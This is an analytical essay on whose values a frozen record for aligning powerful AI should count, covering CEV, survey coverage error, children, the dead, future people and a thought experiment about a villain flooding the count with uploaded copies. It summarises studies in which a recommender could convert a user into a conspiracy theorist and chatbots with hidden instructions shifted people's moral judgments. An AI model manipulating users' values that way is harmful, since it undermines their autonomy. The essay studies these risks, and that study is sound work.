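# Who gets counted when humanity's values are recorded for AI

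## What a record of human values is and what it means to be counted in it

A value record is data that developers collect on what people value, to guide how an AI system behaves. Some proposals for powerful AI would fix this record on a set date, called the freeze date, so that later changes in people's values or in the population cannot alter it. Any such record needs a rule for whose values it includes. The rule gives some groups more influence and others less, so people have reason to fight over it, and perhaps to change the population it counts.

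No agreed global record of human values exists, so the evidence on whom one should count is indirect. Philosophers and AI researchers have built thought experiments about who belongs in a record and how someone might inflate a headcount. Governments have long used censuses to allocate power, and a few have frozen the population figures they use for it. Researchers have also audited existing value surveys and AI datasets, and some have tested whether a model turns out differently when different people supply the answers.

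### Why fix a date at all

An AI system can change the values that it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Standard training treats a person's preferences as one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each of the AI's actions. Carroll and colleagues let that function change over time, including in response to the AI's actions, so it matters a great deal which version of the person's preferences is used to score the AI.

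Their example is Bob, whom a recommender system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now would hate this, and scores the first dose of conspiracy content at minus 100. Once converted, he scores every further dose at plus 100. Suppose the system must maximize the total score, with each step scored by Bob as he is at that step. Over three steps or more, the best plan is to convert him, even if no designer intended it, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss.

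If we score everything by Bob's original preferences, that gain disappears. The same reasoning supports a frozen record of human values, because values measured after the AI has acted may be ones the AI produced.

How far chatbots move people's values in practice is less clear. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to push each rating up or down. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and it was 6.81 two weeks later among the 47 people who came back. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. The sample is small, and the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is how extreme ratings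 tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. The comparison ratings were near the middle of the scale, where such drift would hardly show. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation.

A gentler kind of conversation had a weaker effect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice on real dilemmas and fill in a standard values questionnaire. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The prompt named no values and told the chatbot not to recommend anything. Compared with people who only read AI-written considerations, those who chatted shifted their priorities towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. The difference had almost vanished by the next task, so a single neutral chat probably does little harm to a record unless people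 fill in the questionnaire straight afterwards.

Slow, cumulative influence is the bigger worry and is harder to test. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs from data, reinforce those beliefs in conversation, and then train on what people write next. If the loop is strong, a record becomes less trustworthy the longer people wait to make it. It may already be somewhat late, because Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and a freeze does not undo earlier influence.

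Freezing preferences also creates problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the freeze date, a system that serves his frozen preferences will keep him one, and will pull him back if he recovers by himself. Carroll and colleagues also borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose great ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his earlier ambition makes him a poet and keeps him miserable. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count over time. Each either rewards the AI for influence that people may not want or allows it to do very little.

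People also change their minds for good reasons. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, argue that an AI system should ideally follow "legitimate" changes in moral reasoning, which a fixed record cannot do. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in which an assistant that fits its user closely earns trust, the user relies on it more, and its influence then holds the user to preferences it learned long ago. Mistakes in a record matter more the longer it stays in force. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that advanced AI would make it feasible to store detailed values without loss, and to build institutions that act on them for millions of years. If a record lasted that long, a mistake about whom to include would be very hard to undo.

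### Two forms a record can take

The most familiar record of human values is a dataset. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) divides alignment into eliciting values from people, reconciling them into a target, and training the model on that target. In the most common version, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Carroll and colleagues point out that, on one reading, this procedure already treats people's values as fixed in a small way, since the developer learns what people want at the start and optimises for it from then on.

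Such a dataset holds mostly preferences, and whether preferences amount to values is disputed. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute.

The other form, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is far more speculative. It is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words but fail to help him. CEV applies this distinction between what people ask for and what they want to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together",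 and it would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, so agreement is more than a majority vote. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge widely, the AI should leave the matter open.

CEV needs an extrapolation base, the set of people whose values it starts from. The base determines who counts, as a list of respondents does in a survey, though CEV needs no questionnaire. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, sets the base at currently existing humans, for reasons that bear on children and the dead. The entry also explains that the AI could not simply predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years and act on that, because the AI would itself affect the answer, which is the same worry that motivates a freeze date.

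### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Designers of both forms face the same decisions. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, names three. Standing is the question of whose values go into the process that sets the AI's values. Measurement is how the designers find out what those values are, and aggregation is how they combine them into one guide for action.

Each of these choices affects the result. A self-driving car that learns from its passengers gives standing to them but not to other people who breathe its exhaust. To illustrate measurement, Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from how she drives will speed, while one that learns from how she thinks people ought to drive will save energy. Either answer has some claim to be her real view. Aggregation mattered for Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from whoever talked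 to it and turned vulgar after a vocal minority talked to it a great deal. Giving each person one vote might have produced something better.

Baum argues that these questions cannot be handed to the AI or to the public, because they must be decided before there is any result to consult. To ask what humanity thinks about who should have standing, someone must first decide whom to ask, how to ask them, and how to add up the replies. Baum compares this to "who gets to vote on who gets to vote". In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

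The men in that example did widen the electorate, so a defender of CEV can reply that the starting rule only needs to be good enough to correct itself. Yudkowsky argues roughly this when he calls CEV an "initial dynamic", which may replace itself with whatever people turn out to want. Arbital uses the same reasoning against building animals into the base: if people ought to care about animals, their extrapolated wishes will reflect that.

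The main question is whether different starting points lead to the same result. Suppose one designer starts with adults only and another starts with everyone over ten. If the adults, on reflection, would admit the children, the two designs may well converge. If each group would vote to keep its original rule, both results are stable and self-consistent, and the designer's first choice permanently decides who is counted. Yudkowsky concedes that programmers choose the starting point and that different starting definitions might either converge or settle in different places, but he does not establish which would happen. Until someone does, Baum has the stronger argument, and the choice of whom to count at the outset needs its own defence.

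### Coverage error and what weighting can do

Even when it is settled who has standing, a record can miss people. Suppose a project sets out to record what the adults of one country value. Its target population, the people the record is supposed to represent, is all of those adults. The project draws its respondents from a list of people who are online, which is its sampling frame. A quarter of the adults are offline and have no chance of being on the list, and the resulting error is called coverage error.

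Now suppose that 60% of online adults hold some view, and 40% of offline adults do. The recorded figure will be 60%. The true figure is three quarters of 60 plus one quarter of 40, which is 55%. The gap follows a simple rule:

bias = share left out × (average among those covered − average among those left out)

Here that is 0.25 × (60 − 40), or 5 percentage points. The rule follows from writing the true average as a mixture of the two groups and subtracting it from the average of the covered group. It doesn't depend on the number of respondents, so a million online answers would give the same 60% as a thousand. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, on surveys of maternal and child health, makes the same point about any survey that gives some people no chance of selection. The people missing from household surveys include the homeless, nomads and those living in institutions.

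By the same rule, coverage error is harmless when the two groups agree on a question, because the bias is then zero however many people the frame omits. A single frame can therefore be fine for one question and badly off for the next, as *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe* stresses. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2015) compared 406 survey items with and without people who were offline, and only nine moved by 5 points or more. This was partly because the offline group was small. With one person in ten left out, the groups would have to differ by 50 points to shift a result by 5. *A Deeper Dive into the Digital Divide* (Dutwin and Buskirk, 2022) is less reassuring. It examined nearly 5,000 variables when about one household in ten had no internet, and still found substantive differences.

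Projects usually try to correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches known shares of the population. This helps, but only partly. Suppose half of the country's adults are over 50, and the offline quarter consists of 20 older and 5 younger people out of every 100 adults. That leaves 30 older and 45 younger people online. Half of the older ones and two thirds of the younger ones hold the view, which gives 45 people out of 75, the same 60% as before. Older people are 40% of the respondents but 50% of the country, so the project counts each of their answers 1.25 times and scales the younger answers down to match. This lowers the figure to 58.3%.

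The true figure is still 55%, and weighting has removed 1.7 points of the 5-point error. The rest remains because weighting by age assumes that offline adults think like online adults in the same age group. If they did, about 13 of the 25 offline adults would hold the view, but only 10 do. No one could detect this difference from the online answers alone.

The project cannot weight offline people directly, because a group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample, and a group with no respondents has a sample share of zero. Without some assumption about what offline adults think, the true figure could be anywhere from 45%, if none of them hold the view, to 70%, if all of them do.

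Researchers who measure death rates have faced this problem. *Measuring Adult Mortality Using Sibling Survival* estimates adult deaths in 44 countries from interviews in which women report which of their brothers and sisters are still alive. Families with many deaths have fewer survivors to interview, so the method gives those survivors extra weight. But weighting cannot account for families in which every sister has died, because nobody is left to interview, so the researchers needed a separate correction for them. Families with only brothers could never enter the sample either, and the researchers assumed that men in these families died at the same rate as men who had sisters.

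The better remedy for offline adults is to ask them. *Health estimate differences between six independent web surveys* notes that some survey agencies draw names from a population register and invite those people to take part online, and that providing internet access to those without it may reduce the gap. Nobody can ask the dead or people not yet born, and infants cannot answer a questionnaire. Any place they have in a record depends on an assumption about what they value or on a stand-in (a person, text or model) that answers on their behalf.

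## Arguments over children, the dead and future people

Someone has to decide whether the dead and the unborn belong in the record before anyone looks for a stand-in for them. Political theorists call this difficulty the boundary problem when it arises in democracies. Baum's question of who gets to vote on who gets to vote is circular in the same way. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings made the point about national self-determination in 1956, when he wrote that somebody must decide who the people are before the people can decide anything. The political scientist Frederick Whelan named the problem in 1983 and thought that democratic theory could not solve it.

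The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius argues that this circularity is a problem only if democracy is merely a method for making decisions. If democracy is also an ideal about who should have power over what, we can use that ideal to work out who belongs without first holding a vote.

The usual candidate for such an ideal is the all-affected principle, which gives everyone whose interests a decision affects a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin examined the principle in 2007 and found that its obvious reading is circular. Suppose a town votes on whether to build a dam that would cut off a downstream village's water. The villagers are affected only if the town builds the dam, so whether they deserve a vote depends on the result, which may depend on whether they had one. Goodin proposed including everyone whom the decision might affect, under any option that could come up. Since almost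 anything could come up, he accepted that this gives nearly everyone in the world a say in nearly everything.

For a value record, the principle covers even more people, because it isn't limited to those now alive. Someone born in 2150 could spend her whole life under an AI that follows a record frozen before her birth. The word "might" also brings in people who will exist only if the decision goes a particular way. Taken literally, the principle makes the living a tiny minority of those who count. Anyone who wants a smaller record needs a reason to leave some of these people out.

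### Why stop at the living

In the Arbital entry on CEV, Yudkowsky argues for counting everyone alive now and no one else, mostly because people could agree to it. If developers leave people out, those people have reason to fight over the AI, so the rule should be one that everybody can accept without a long negotiation. Game theorists call such a solution a Schelling point, meaning an option that people converge on because it stands out. An equal share for each living person is simple, and it covers everyone who takes part in politics today.

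The dead are an awkward case for this argument, as the entry acknowledges. Some of them contributed to the project, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about self-improving machines in the 1960s. Their values would also be less alien than those of animals or extraterrestrials. The remaining reason to exclude them is that they cannot withdraw their support. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, cannot object to being left out, and the AI can still include him later if a supermajority of the living would want that on reflection.

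Very young children, members of uncontacted tribes, and people whose bodies are in frozen storage in the hope of revival cannot withdraw their support either. Arbital counts them anyway, for four reasons. Ignoring powerless people seems worse when they are alive than when they are dead. All three groups will be present in the future that the AI shapes. Their relatives might take offence if they were left out. And including them keeps the rule for who counts simple.

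Most of these reasons don't separate the living from everyone else. People born next year will be present in that future too. A widow can take offence on her husband's behalf as readily as a mother can for her baby. If Szilard is excluded because he can't protest, the baby would be excluded too. The first reason favours the living, but it relies on an intuition that Dennis, in the next paragraph, would reject. The main remaining reason for drawing the line at the living is simplicity, which doesn't make the line fair.

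In a reply printed beneath the entry, a commenter doubts that the line is an obvious one to agree on. The commenter imagines five people, each with a different rule. Alice wants equal weight for every living person. Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their current influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter finds none of these rules compelling enough to end the argument.

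A more damaging point in the same reply is that equal weights would give powerful people a reason to fight. If the aim is to prevent fighting, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Under equal weights, almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved would go from a great deal of influence to one share in eight billion. Similarly, someone who became dictator of the world would face justified objections whether they shared all resources equally or left them where they are. Great wealth would ease the conflict for people who only want a good life of their own. It would help less with people who care how the whole world goes, because their wishes compete however rich everyone becomes.

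Keeping the peace and being fair are different aims, and they lead to different rules. A rule meant to keep the peace should weight people by their power, so babies would get whatever their relatives can demand for them. Fairness requires including babies, but then Szilard's silence is no reason to leave him out. Arbital relies on the first aim to exclude the dead and on the second to include the powerless. Equal weight for the living is best understood as a compromise between the two. Many countries already profess "one person, one vote", so this rule starts with support that Bob's and Dennis's rules lack. It is unclear whether the few governments and companies that could build such an AI would accept it.

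### If the living can decide, why not the developers?

Much of the case for extrapolating the wishes of only a narrow group is that those left out lose nothing. As with animals, the argument goes, the living will on reflection look after the dead and the unborn if they ought to. But this argument would equally justify extrapolating only the developers' wishes, since those would include care for the rest of humanity if the developers ought to care.

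Two of Arbital's reasons for leaving animals out of the base are that we might be wrong to think they belong there, and that their extrapolated wishes might turn out to be horrible. The entry concedes that both reasons would equally justify leaving out every human who did not work on the project. Its answer is that leaving out other people could cause conflict, because they can get angry, withhold their support or try to stop the project, while animals and the dead cannot.

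Yudkowsky also imagines a team of programmers one would not trust, from al-Qaeda, and advises them to extrapolate humanity without checking that it ends up following Islam. Anyone who wants that team not to impose its beliefs should not impose their own. A developer might answer that he can tell his own colleagues from terrorists. Someone once suggested using Nobel laureates as the base on roughly these grounds, since they are few enough to study in detail and presumably civilised. But the science prizes reward discovery, and people who make discoveries are not necessarily decent. If the problem is that eight billion minds are too many to study, a random sample of living people would be just as small and much less skewed.

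The developers do get something in the later version of the proposal. The worry there is that 90% of humanity might, even after reflection, accept a world in which people may create artificial minds and hurt them. Arbital describes a check against this:

1. The AI works out the extrapolated wishes of everyone alive.
2. It works out those of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and these can only approve or reject the first result.
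3. If they reject it, the AI starts again from everyone, but discards whatever in people's extrapolated reasoning would ignore others if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors approve or reject this second result, and a second rejection shuts the AI down.

This gives the developers a veto but no power to edit. That is still more power than anyone else has, and no one holds a similar veto on behalf of the dead or future people.

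In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret disputes the claim that extrapolating the values of only some individuals does no harm to the rest. Consider one version of CEV that extrapolates only the values of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, and another that extrapolates only men's values. On reflection, the executive might care about everyone else as much as himself, and men might care about women as much as themselves. Few of us would accept either design on that possibility alone, because the people left out would suffer if it turned out to be false.

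Moret writes about animals and possible digital minds, and he thinks the danger is greater for them because people tend to care most about those who are close and similar to themselves. Dead and future humans are somewhere in between. They belong to our species, and some to our families, but most are very distant in time. The comparison with the chief executive is probably too harsh in the case of our grandchildren, but it seems about right for people living ten thousand years from now.

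The living could also use their power to shrink the base. Yudkowsky considers a world in which 80% of people remain selfish even after extrapolation and might vote to rewrite the process to include only themselves. He calls this a real possibility but declines to build in a safeguard, because any safeguard adds complexity and might rule out something wiser than its designer understood. That is a defensible risk to take with people who are included when the process starts, but anyone left out at that point depends on those included to let them in.

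### Children

About a quarter of humanity is under 15, as Baum points out, so children are by far the largest living group that a record is likely to omit. By the rule for coverage error, omitting them would shift the result by one point for every four points of difference between children's and adults' views. Baum notes, for example, that young people tend to be more accepting of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. This difference hardly matters for a self-driving car, but it could matter a good deal for a chatbot or a security robot that enforces proper behaviour in public.

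Elections exclude children because children supposedly can't make reasoned judgments about candidates. This is a weaker reason to leave them out of a record of values. A child can tell you what matters to her without understanding tax policy, and coherent extrapolated volition is meant to supply the knowledge and maturity that people lack. The philosopher Eric Wiland argues that children should have the vote unless there is a good reason to withhold it. If he is right, leaving them out of a record of values should also require a good reason, but value surveys usually set a minimum age.

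A better argument against including children is that the record can't be changed after the freeze date, and their answers are likely to go out of date soonest. A voter who chooses badly at ten could choose again at fourteen. But children will live with a permanent record longest, and a ten-year-old who contributes to it might spend another seventy years under an AI that follows what she and others thought at the time.

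A rule with no minimum age also needs to specify when a person begins. If it counts everyone alive on the freeze date, its designers must decide whether that includes a baby due the following week. Birth is a simple place to draw the line, but choosing it, or any earlier point, means taking a side in the bitter political dispute over abortion.

One familiar solution is to let parents speak for their children. Baum thinks that leaving children out may not matter greatly if their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. This is plausible for a child's welfare, since most parents want their children to be healthy and safe and to have good schools. It is much less plausible for a child's values, because in Baum's own example the child's opinion is likely to differ from the parent's.

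In 1986, the demographer Paul Demeny proposed letting parents vote on behalf of their children, a system now known as Demeny voting. He was worried about low birth rates and wanted politicians to pay more attention to families. Members of the German parliament proposed a similar scheme in 2003, without success.

Letting parents vote on their children's behalf can greatly shift the balance of power. In a group of 25 children, their 30 parents and 45 other adults, the parents hold 30 of 75 votes, or 40%, if only adults are counted. If they also cast their children's votes, they hold 55 of 100, a majority. This corrects the omission of children only if parents vote as their children would. If they repeat their own views instead, adults without children lose influence and the children are no better represented. Nobody can tell from the ballots which of these has happened. The scheme also gives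 larger families more votes, so people who care about the outcome have a reason to have more children.

The other solution applies only to CEV. Some people discussing the proposal online have suggested that the AI should first simulate each child growing up and then extrapolate the resulting adult. They argue that morality develops with age. A three-year-old is more selfish than a thirty-year-old, and might not become a decent adult just by knowing more and thinking faster.

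A sceptic in the same discussion replied that this misjudges the distances, because what an ordinary thirty-year-old wants today is also very far from anything one could safely give a superintelligence. A process that can bridge that gap should also be able to start from what a three-year-old wants, and nobody should run a process on adults if it can't. That seems right as far as safety goes, though neither side can show much without a working theory of extrapolation.

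Growing children in simulation raises a further difficulty, because the adult a child becomes depends on her parents, her language and any religion she is raised in. To run the simulation, the AI has to choose an upbringing, which means choosing many of the values it was supposed to discover. The obvious choice is the child's actual family, but that gives the parents much of the influence that Demeny voting would give them.

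In 2004, Yudkowsky argued that a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult human, because that plan exists in the infant's genes and parents. An AI that extrapolated the infant on its own terms might therefore produce a strange "super-infant" that never wanted to grow up in our sense. He suggested letting humanity as a whole decide instead, perhaps by requiring a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before choosing what to become next. He treats this as one possible outcome of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) rather than part of its design. Children thus count from the start, while everyone's combined wishes determine what growing up should mean for them. That is reasonable, but most of the people deciding would be adults.

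### The dead

The best-known argument for counting the dead comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton, who defended tradition in *Orthodoxy* (1908) as "the democracy of the dead". He argued that democrats, who refuse to disqualify people for the accident of their birth, should not disqualify them for the accident of their death. In his view, customs reflect the judgment of many ordinary people, and the living should not assume they know better.

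Philosophers have long disputed whether the dead can have claims of their own. Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because it is absent while we exist and we are gone once it comes. On this view, no decision about a record can be good or bad for a dead person. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg disagreed. He thought that having an interest means having a stake in how something turns out, and things can turn out badly after we die. If a woman spends her life assembling an archive and her trustees burn it the week after her funeral, it seems strange to say that this was no misfortune for her.

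George Pitcher said that the living woman suffers the misfortune, not her corpse, and Feinberg adopted this answer. While she was working, it was already true that her life's work would come to nothing, though nobody knew it. The fire makes that true without changing her in the past, much as an event next year can make it true today that this is the last peaceful summer. Ernest Partridge rejected even this view. He held that the dead have no interests, and that we keep promises to them because the living want to be able to rely on such promises after they die.

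One can accept Feinberg's side of this and still leave the dead out of a value record. The woman's claim concerned her own archive. Wills and burial wishes also concern a person's own affairs, and an AI could honour them even if the record didn't mention them. But a value record is mostly about how other people should live. A man who died in 1850 may have wanted women never to vote, and it's hard to see how he is wronged when they do.

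The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. The eight billion alive today are about 7% of them, so under Dennis's rule the dead would outvote the living by almost 14 to 1. The estimate is rough, since nobody counted births for most of human history, but no plausible correction would put the living in the majority. Nearly half of those 117 billion were born before the year 1, and before modern medicine roughly half of all children died before they grew up. Most people in a record of everyone who ever lived would therefore have left no trace of their opinions, many of them because they died as infants, and the few who left writing were mostly men.

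The effect of counting the dead depends on whether a record extrapolates from their preferences. An ordinary dataset of preferences doesn't, so including them would give power over the future to people whom it would horrify, which would be disastrous by almost any living person's standards. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, where interracial marriage would have repelled even most abolitionists.

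CEV is supposed to avoid this. In Arbital's example, if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values directly, it would have pursued glorious death in battle. If they had written a CEV mechanism instead, the result should not have ruined the future for us.

If this is right, and people from very different eras would end up wanting much the same things, leaving the dead out of the base makes little difference. If it's wrong, and the Greeks would have ended up with values that we reject on reflection, the living have a reason to keep the dead out. The argument for including the dead is therefore weak in both cases. But in the second case, the living would also have to admit that later generations could reject their values in the same way, which makes the argument for including future people much stronger.

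This problem is more acute if the record is frozen on a set date. About 120 years later, everyone whose values are in it will have died, and the AI will still be following it. The dead will then have a say over the living, but only the dead of one generation. People who would never let their ancestors govern them have reason to hesitate before making such a record permanent.

### Future people

Baum thinks future generations are at greater risk than children, because most of them have no one alive today who relates to them as a parent does to a child. The Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years, and other parts of the universe for much longer. A powerful AI that gives standing only to the present generation could use up resources and pollute the planet for that generation's benefit, leaving later generations to cope.

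The usual answer is that present people care about the future and can speak for it, but how much they care is hard to establish. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how people trade present gains against future ones. The discount rates ran from minus 6% a year, at which a later benefit is worth more than an earlier one, to infinity, at which the future is worth nothing. Some of the variation came from what was at stake, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from how the researchers measured it, so the weight people appear to give the future may depend on how they are asked. Even at a moderate rate of 3% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a nineteenth of the same benefit today.

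Giving future people equal weight produces the opposite problem, because the living would have almost no influence over the record. Suppose the population stays at eight billion, people live for 80 years, and humanity lasts another million years, a tiny part of the time Baum has in mind. There would be 100 million births a year and 100 trillion future people in total, or 12,500 for every person alive now.

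Even with equal weight, future people would have little say, because no one can ask them anything. Baum suggests using proxies, people who try to describe what the absent would want, and warns that different ways of handling them could give massively different results. With 12,500 absent people for each one present, the proxies' guesses would make up almost the whole record, and whoever appointed the proxies would control it. Equal weight for future people could therefore concentrate power more than any other rule in practice, even though it sounds the most generous.

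Future people are also hard to identify, which Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Who we are depends on which egg and sperm met, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change how people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, the people alive under one policy will be entirely different from those who would have lived under another.

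Parfit imagines a society that decides to use up its resources. People two centuries later have a lower quality of life than others would have had under conservation, but their lives are still worth living. Under conservation, these people would never have existed, so the choice wasn't worse for them. Parfit still thought it was a bad choice, as most of us do, but he concluded that we can't explain what is wrong with it by pointing to someone it made worse off.

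A value record has the same problem as Goodin's dam, but with whole populations in place of the village. Suppose one possible record leads to a religious world and another to a secular one. Each world would bring up people who mostly approve of the record that produced them. If the designers count the people who will actually exist, each record wins the approval of its own descendants, so counting them can't help the designers choose between the two. Baum gives an example. Most Americans in one survey opposed technologies that would enhance human abilities, so an AI that follows present humans might never allow enhanced "posthumans" to exist. If posthumans had standing, their wish to exist would count in favour of creating them.

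If the designers counted everyone who might exist, any total would come from their choice of which possibilities to list. Possible people include passionate believers in every creed, and there is no sensible way to say how many of each there are.

This objection is decisive against counting future people's values as votes, but much weaker against protecting their interests. We don't know who will be alive in 2300 or what they will believe, but they will need breathable air, and they will probably be glad to have the power to change institutions that don't suit them. Parfit himself suggested that if two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one in which people are worse off is worse, even if the people are different. That judgment, which we can make without knowing who will live, suggests limits on what the living may do with a record, such as a duty to keep it open to revision,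 which a permanent freeze would breach.

In a passage Baum quotes, the economist Stephen Marglin took it as axiomatic in 1963 that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. This is at least arguable for governments, because later governments can repeal what earlier ones did. An AI that served a fixed record of values for thousands of years would give later generations no such chance.

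### Letting the living choose who counts

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a way to count people beyond the living without simply adding everyone else. He finds "all currently living humans" unsatisfying as the group to count. Someone might try to change who is alive, and even if no one did, it seems morally arbitrary to exclude a person who died last week but include one born this morning. He also worries about a tyranny of the present, in which living people adopt policies that are deeply unjust to future people, or to people who might have existed.

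His solution has two stages. In the first, the AI extrapolates living people's wishes only about what should count as a human for this purpose. The answer is a reference class, which might include the dead, future people or merely possible people. In the second, the AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone in that class and acts on them. Hubinger sees little urgency in the idea, since he would rather leave such questions to later people and AIs. He also admits that ordinary CEV might produce the same result if people came to think this way, but he argues that fixing the order in advance removes some of the incentive to tamper with the population.

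Several people replied that the first stage is unnecessary because CEV could start from a rough set, such as everyone alive above a certain level of development, and let that set grow or shrink as people's extrapolated wishes require. One of them added that locking in a procedure gives a faction that dislikes it more reason to seize power before it runs. Another reply was that if people are too selfish to widen the class unprompted, they will also get hundreds of other choices wrong, and forcing this one on them would not fix the result.

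A different reply raised the concern that Hubinger's class could include humans in other branches of reality, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. Those branches could contain very large numbers of very odd civilisations, whose members might outvote the people actually affected. The same reply suggested bargaining with such people where they have something to offer, without giving them an automatic share. That answers the concern about other branches, but it doesn't help future people, who have nothing to bargain with.

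Hubinger's proposal still has the boundary problem, since only the living decide in the first stage. It is promising because they would answer a separate question about who counts before anyone asks what the AI should do. That order helps because people are more likely to choose a fair rule when they don't know how it will affect them.

In CEV, though, the voters by definition know everything the AI knows, so they could work out in advance what each reference class would want and pick the class that gives them the future they prefer. Arbital describes a possible remedy in another context. When the contributors vote on humanity's extrapolated wishes, the AI first removes their strategic reasons, such as the hope that a rejection will lead to something they like better. In the first stage, the AI would similarly have to remove each voter's thoughts about how a wider class would use its influence,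 while keeping their moral reasons for widening it. The two are often hard to separate, because one of the main reasons to include future people is how they would use their influence.

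## Thought experiments about changing the headcount

If every living person has equal weight, anyone can gain influence by changing who is alive. Hubinger designed his two-stage proposal partly to remove that incentive. The computer engineer Wei Dai had illustrated the problem in 2010 with a very short story on the forum LessWrong, *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, in which the villain takes over CEV without hurting anyone.

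### A trillion copies of Dr. Evil

The story is set in 2045. Dr. Evil is racing to build the first superintelligent machine, but he can't catch up with the Singularity Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, which is a week away from running CEV. He has, however, worked out how to scan a brain and run it as software. CEV gives all humans equal weight, and an uploaded human is surely human. If he uploads himself and makes a trillion copies, they will outweigh everyone else.

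At today's population, a trillion copies would leave everyone else with 8.2 billion of 1,008.2 billion shares, or about 0.8% of the weight. He would need only 8.2 billion copies to hold half.

Dr. Evil has room to store only a few hundred uploads, so he uses compression. A computer can store a trillion identical files in little more space than one by keeping the file once and recording how many times to repeat it. Dr. Evil worries that the AI might treat identical copies as a single person, so he gives each copy a different experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still share nearly all their data, so the trillion just fit.

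The differences have to be tiny. Suppose he has room for 300 uploads. The original takes up one, and a trillion sets of differences share the space of the other 299, so each copy gets about 0.3 billionths of an upload's space. If an upload took up a million gigabytes, each copy would have 300 kilobytes, roughly the size of a small photograph file. The plot works only if the AI counts a stored file with one extra snapshot of memory as another human being.

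Many readers who replied to the story thought the plan would fail for other reasons. If Dr. Evil wants to rule the world, so does every copy, and the copies oppose one another. CEV acts where people's wishes agree, so these ambitions might cancel out and leave the rest of humanity in charge. But that protects us only from a villain who wants power for himself. If he wants the world run in a certain way, or destroyed, the copies all agree. Another reader expected Dr. Evil to stop being evil once the AI had extrapolated his wishes, which is possible, but a safeguard shouldn't depend on it.

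A more serious reply was that under CEV the AI works out principles from how human minds make moral decisions in general, rather than by counting votes, so a trillion more examples of one mind would teach it nothing. This may be true of principles that all humans share, but where people still disagree after reflection, CEV needs some way to decide how much each side counts. Yudkowsky's own illustration, which compares a strong wish held by 10% of people with a weak one held by 60%, starts from headcounts. Wei Dai answered that CEV inherits equal weight for each individual from preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. He had come to suspect that this view was seriously wrong, and he offered the story as evidence.

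Someone could skew the count without intending to. One reader imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and splits himself into a trillion branches, each testing a different hypothesis, with a plan to merge them when one finds the answer. If the AI takes its count before the branches merge, he outvotes the rest of humanity.

### When two copies are two people

One defence is to give near-identical copies less weight. A reader of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* suggested counting hours of distinct experience. Someone who has lived for 300,000 hours, about 34 years, would count as one person, and a copy with one hour of its own would count as 1/300,000 of a person. Dr. Evil's trillion copies would then together count as 3.3 million people, or 0.04% of the total.

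The same reader feared that ten trillion copies with an hour each would still overwhelm everyone, but counted by hours lived, they would equal only 33 million people. Dr. Evil would do better to run the copies for longer. If each living person counts as one, a trillion copies that each lived for about 100 days would match all of humanity. But he would need machines that can run a trillion minds, and in the story he can barely store them. So counting hours makes the attack much harder but doesn't rule it out.

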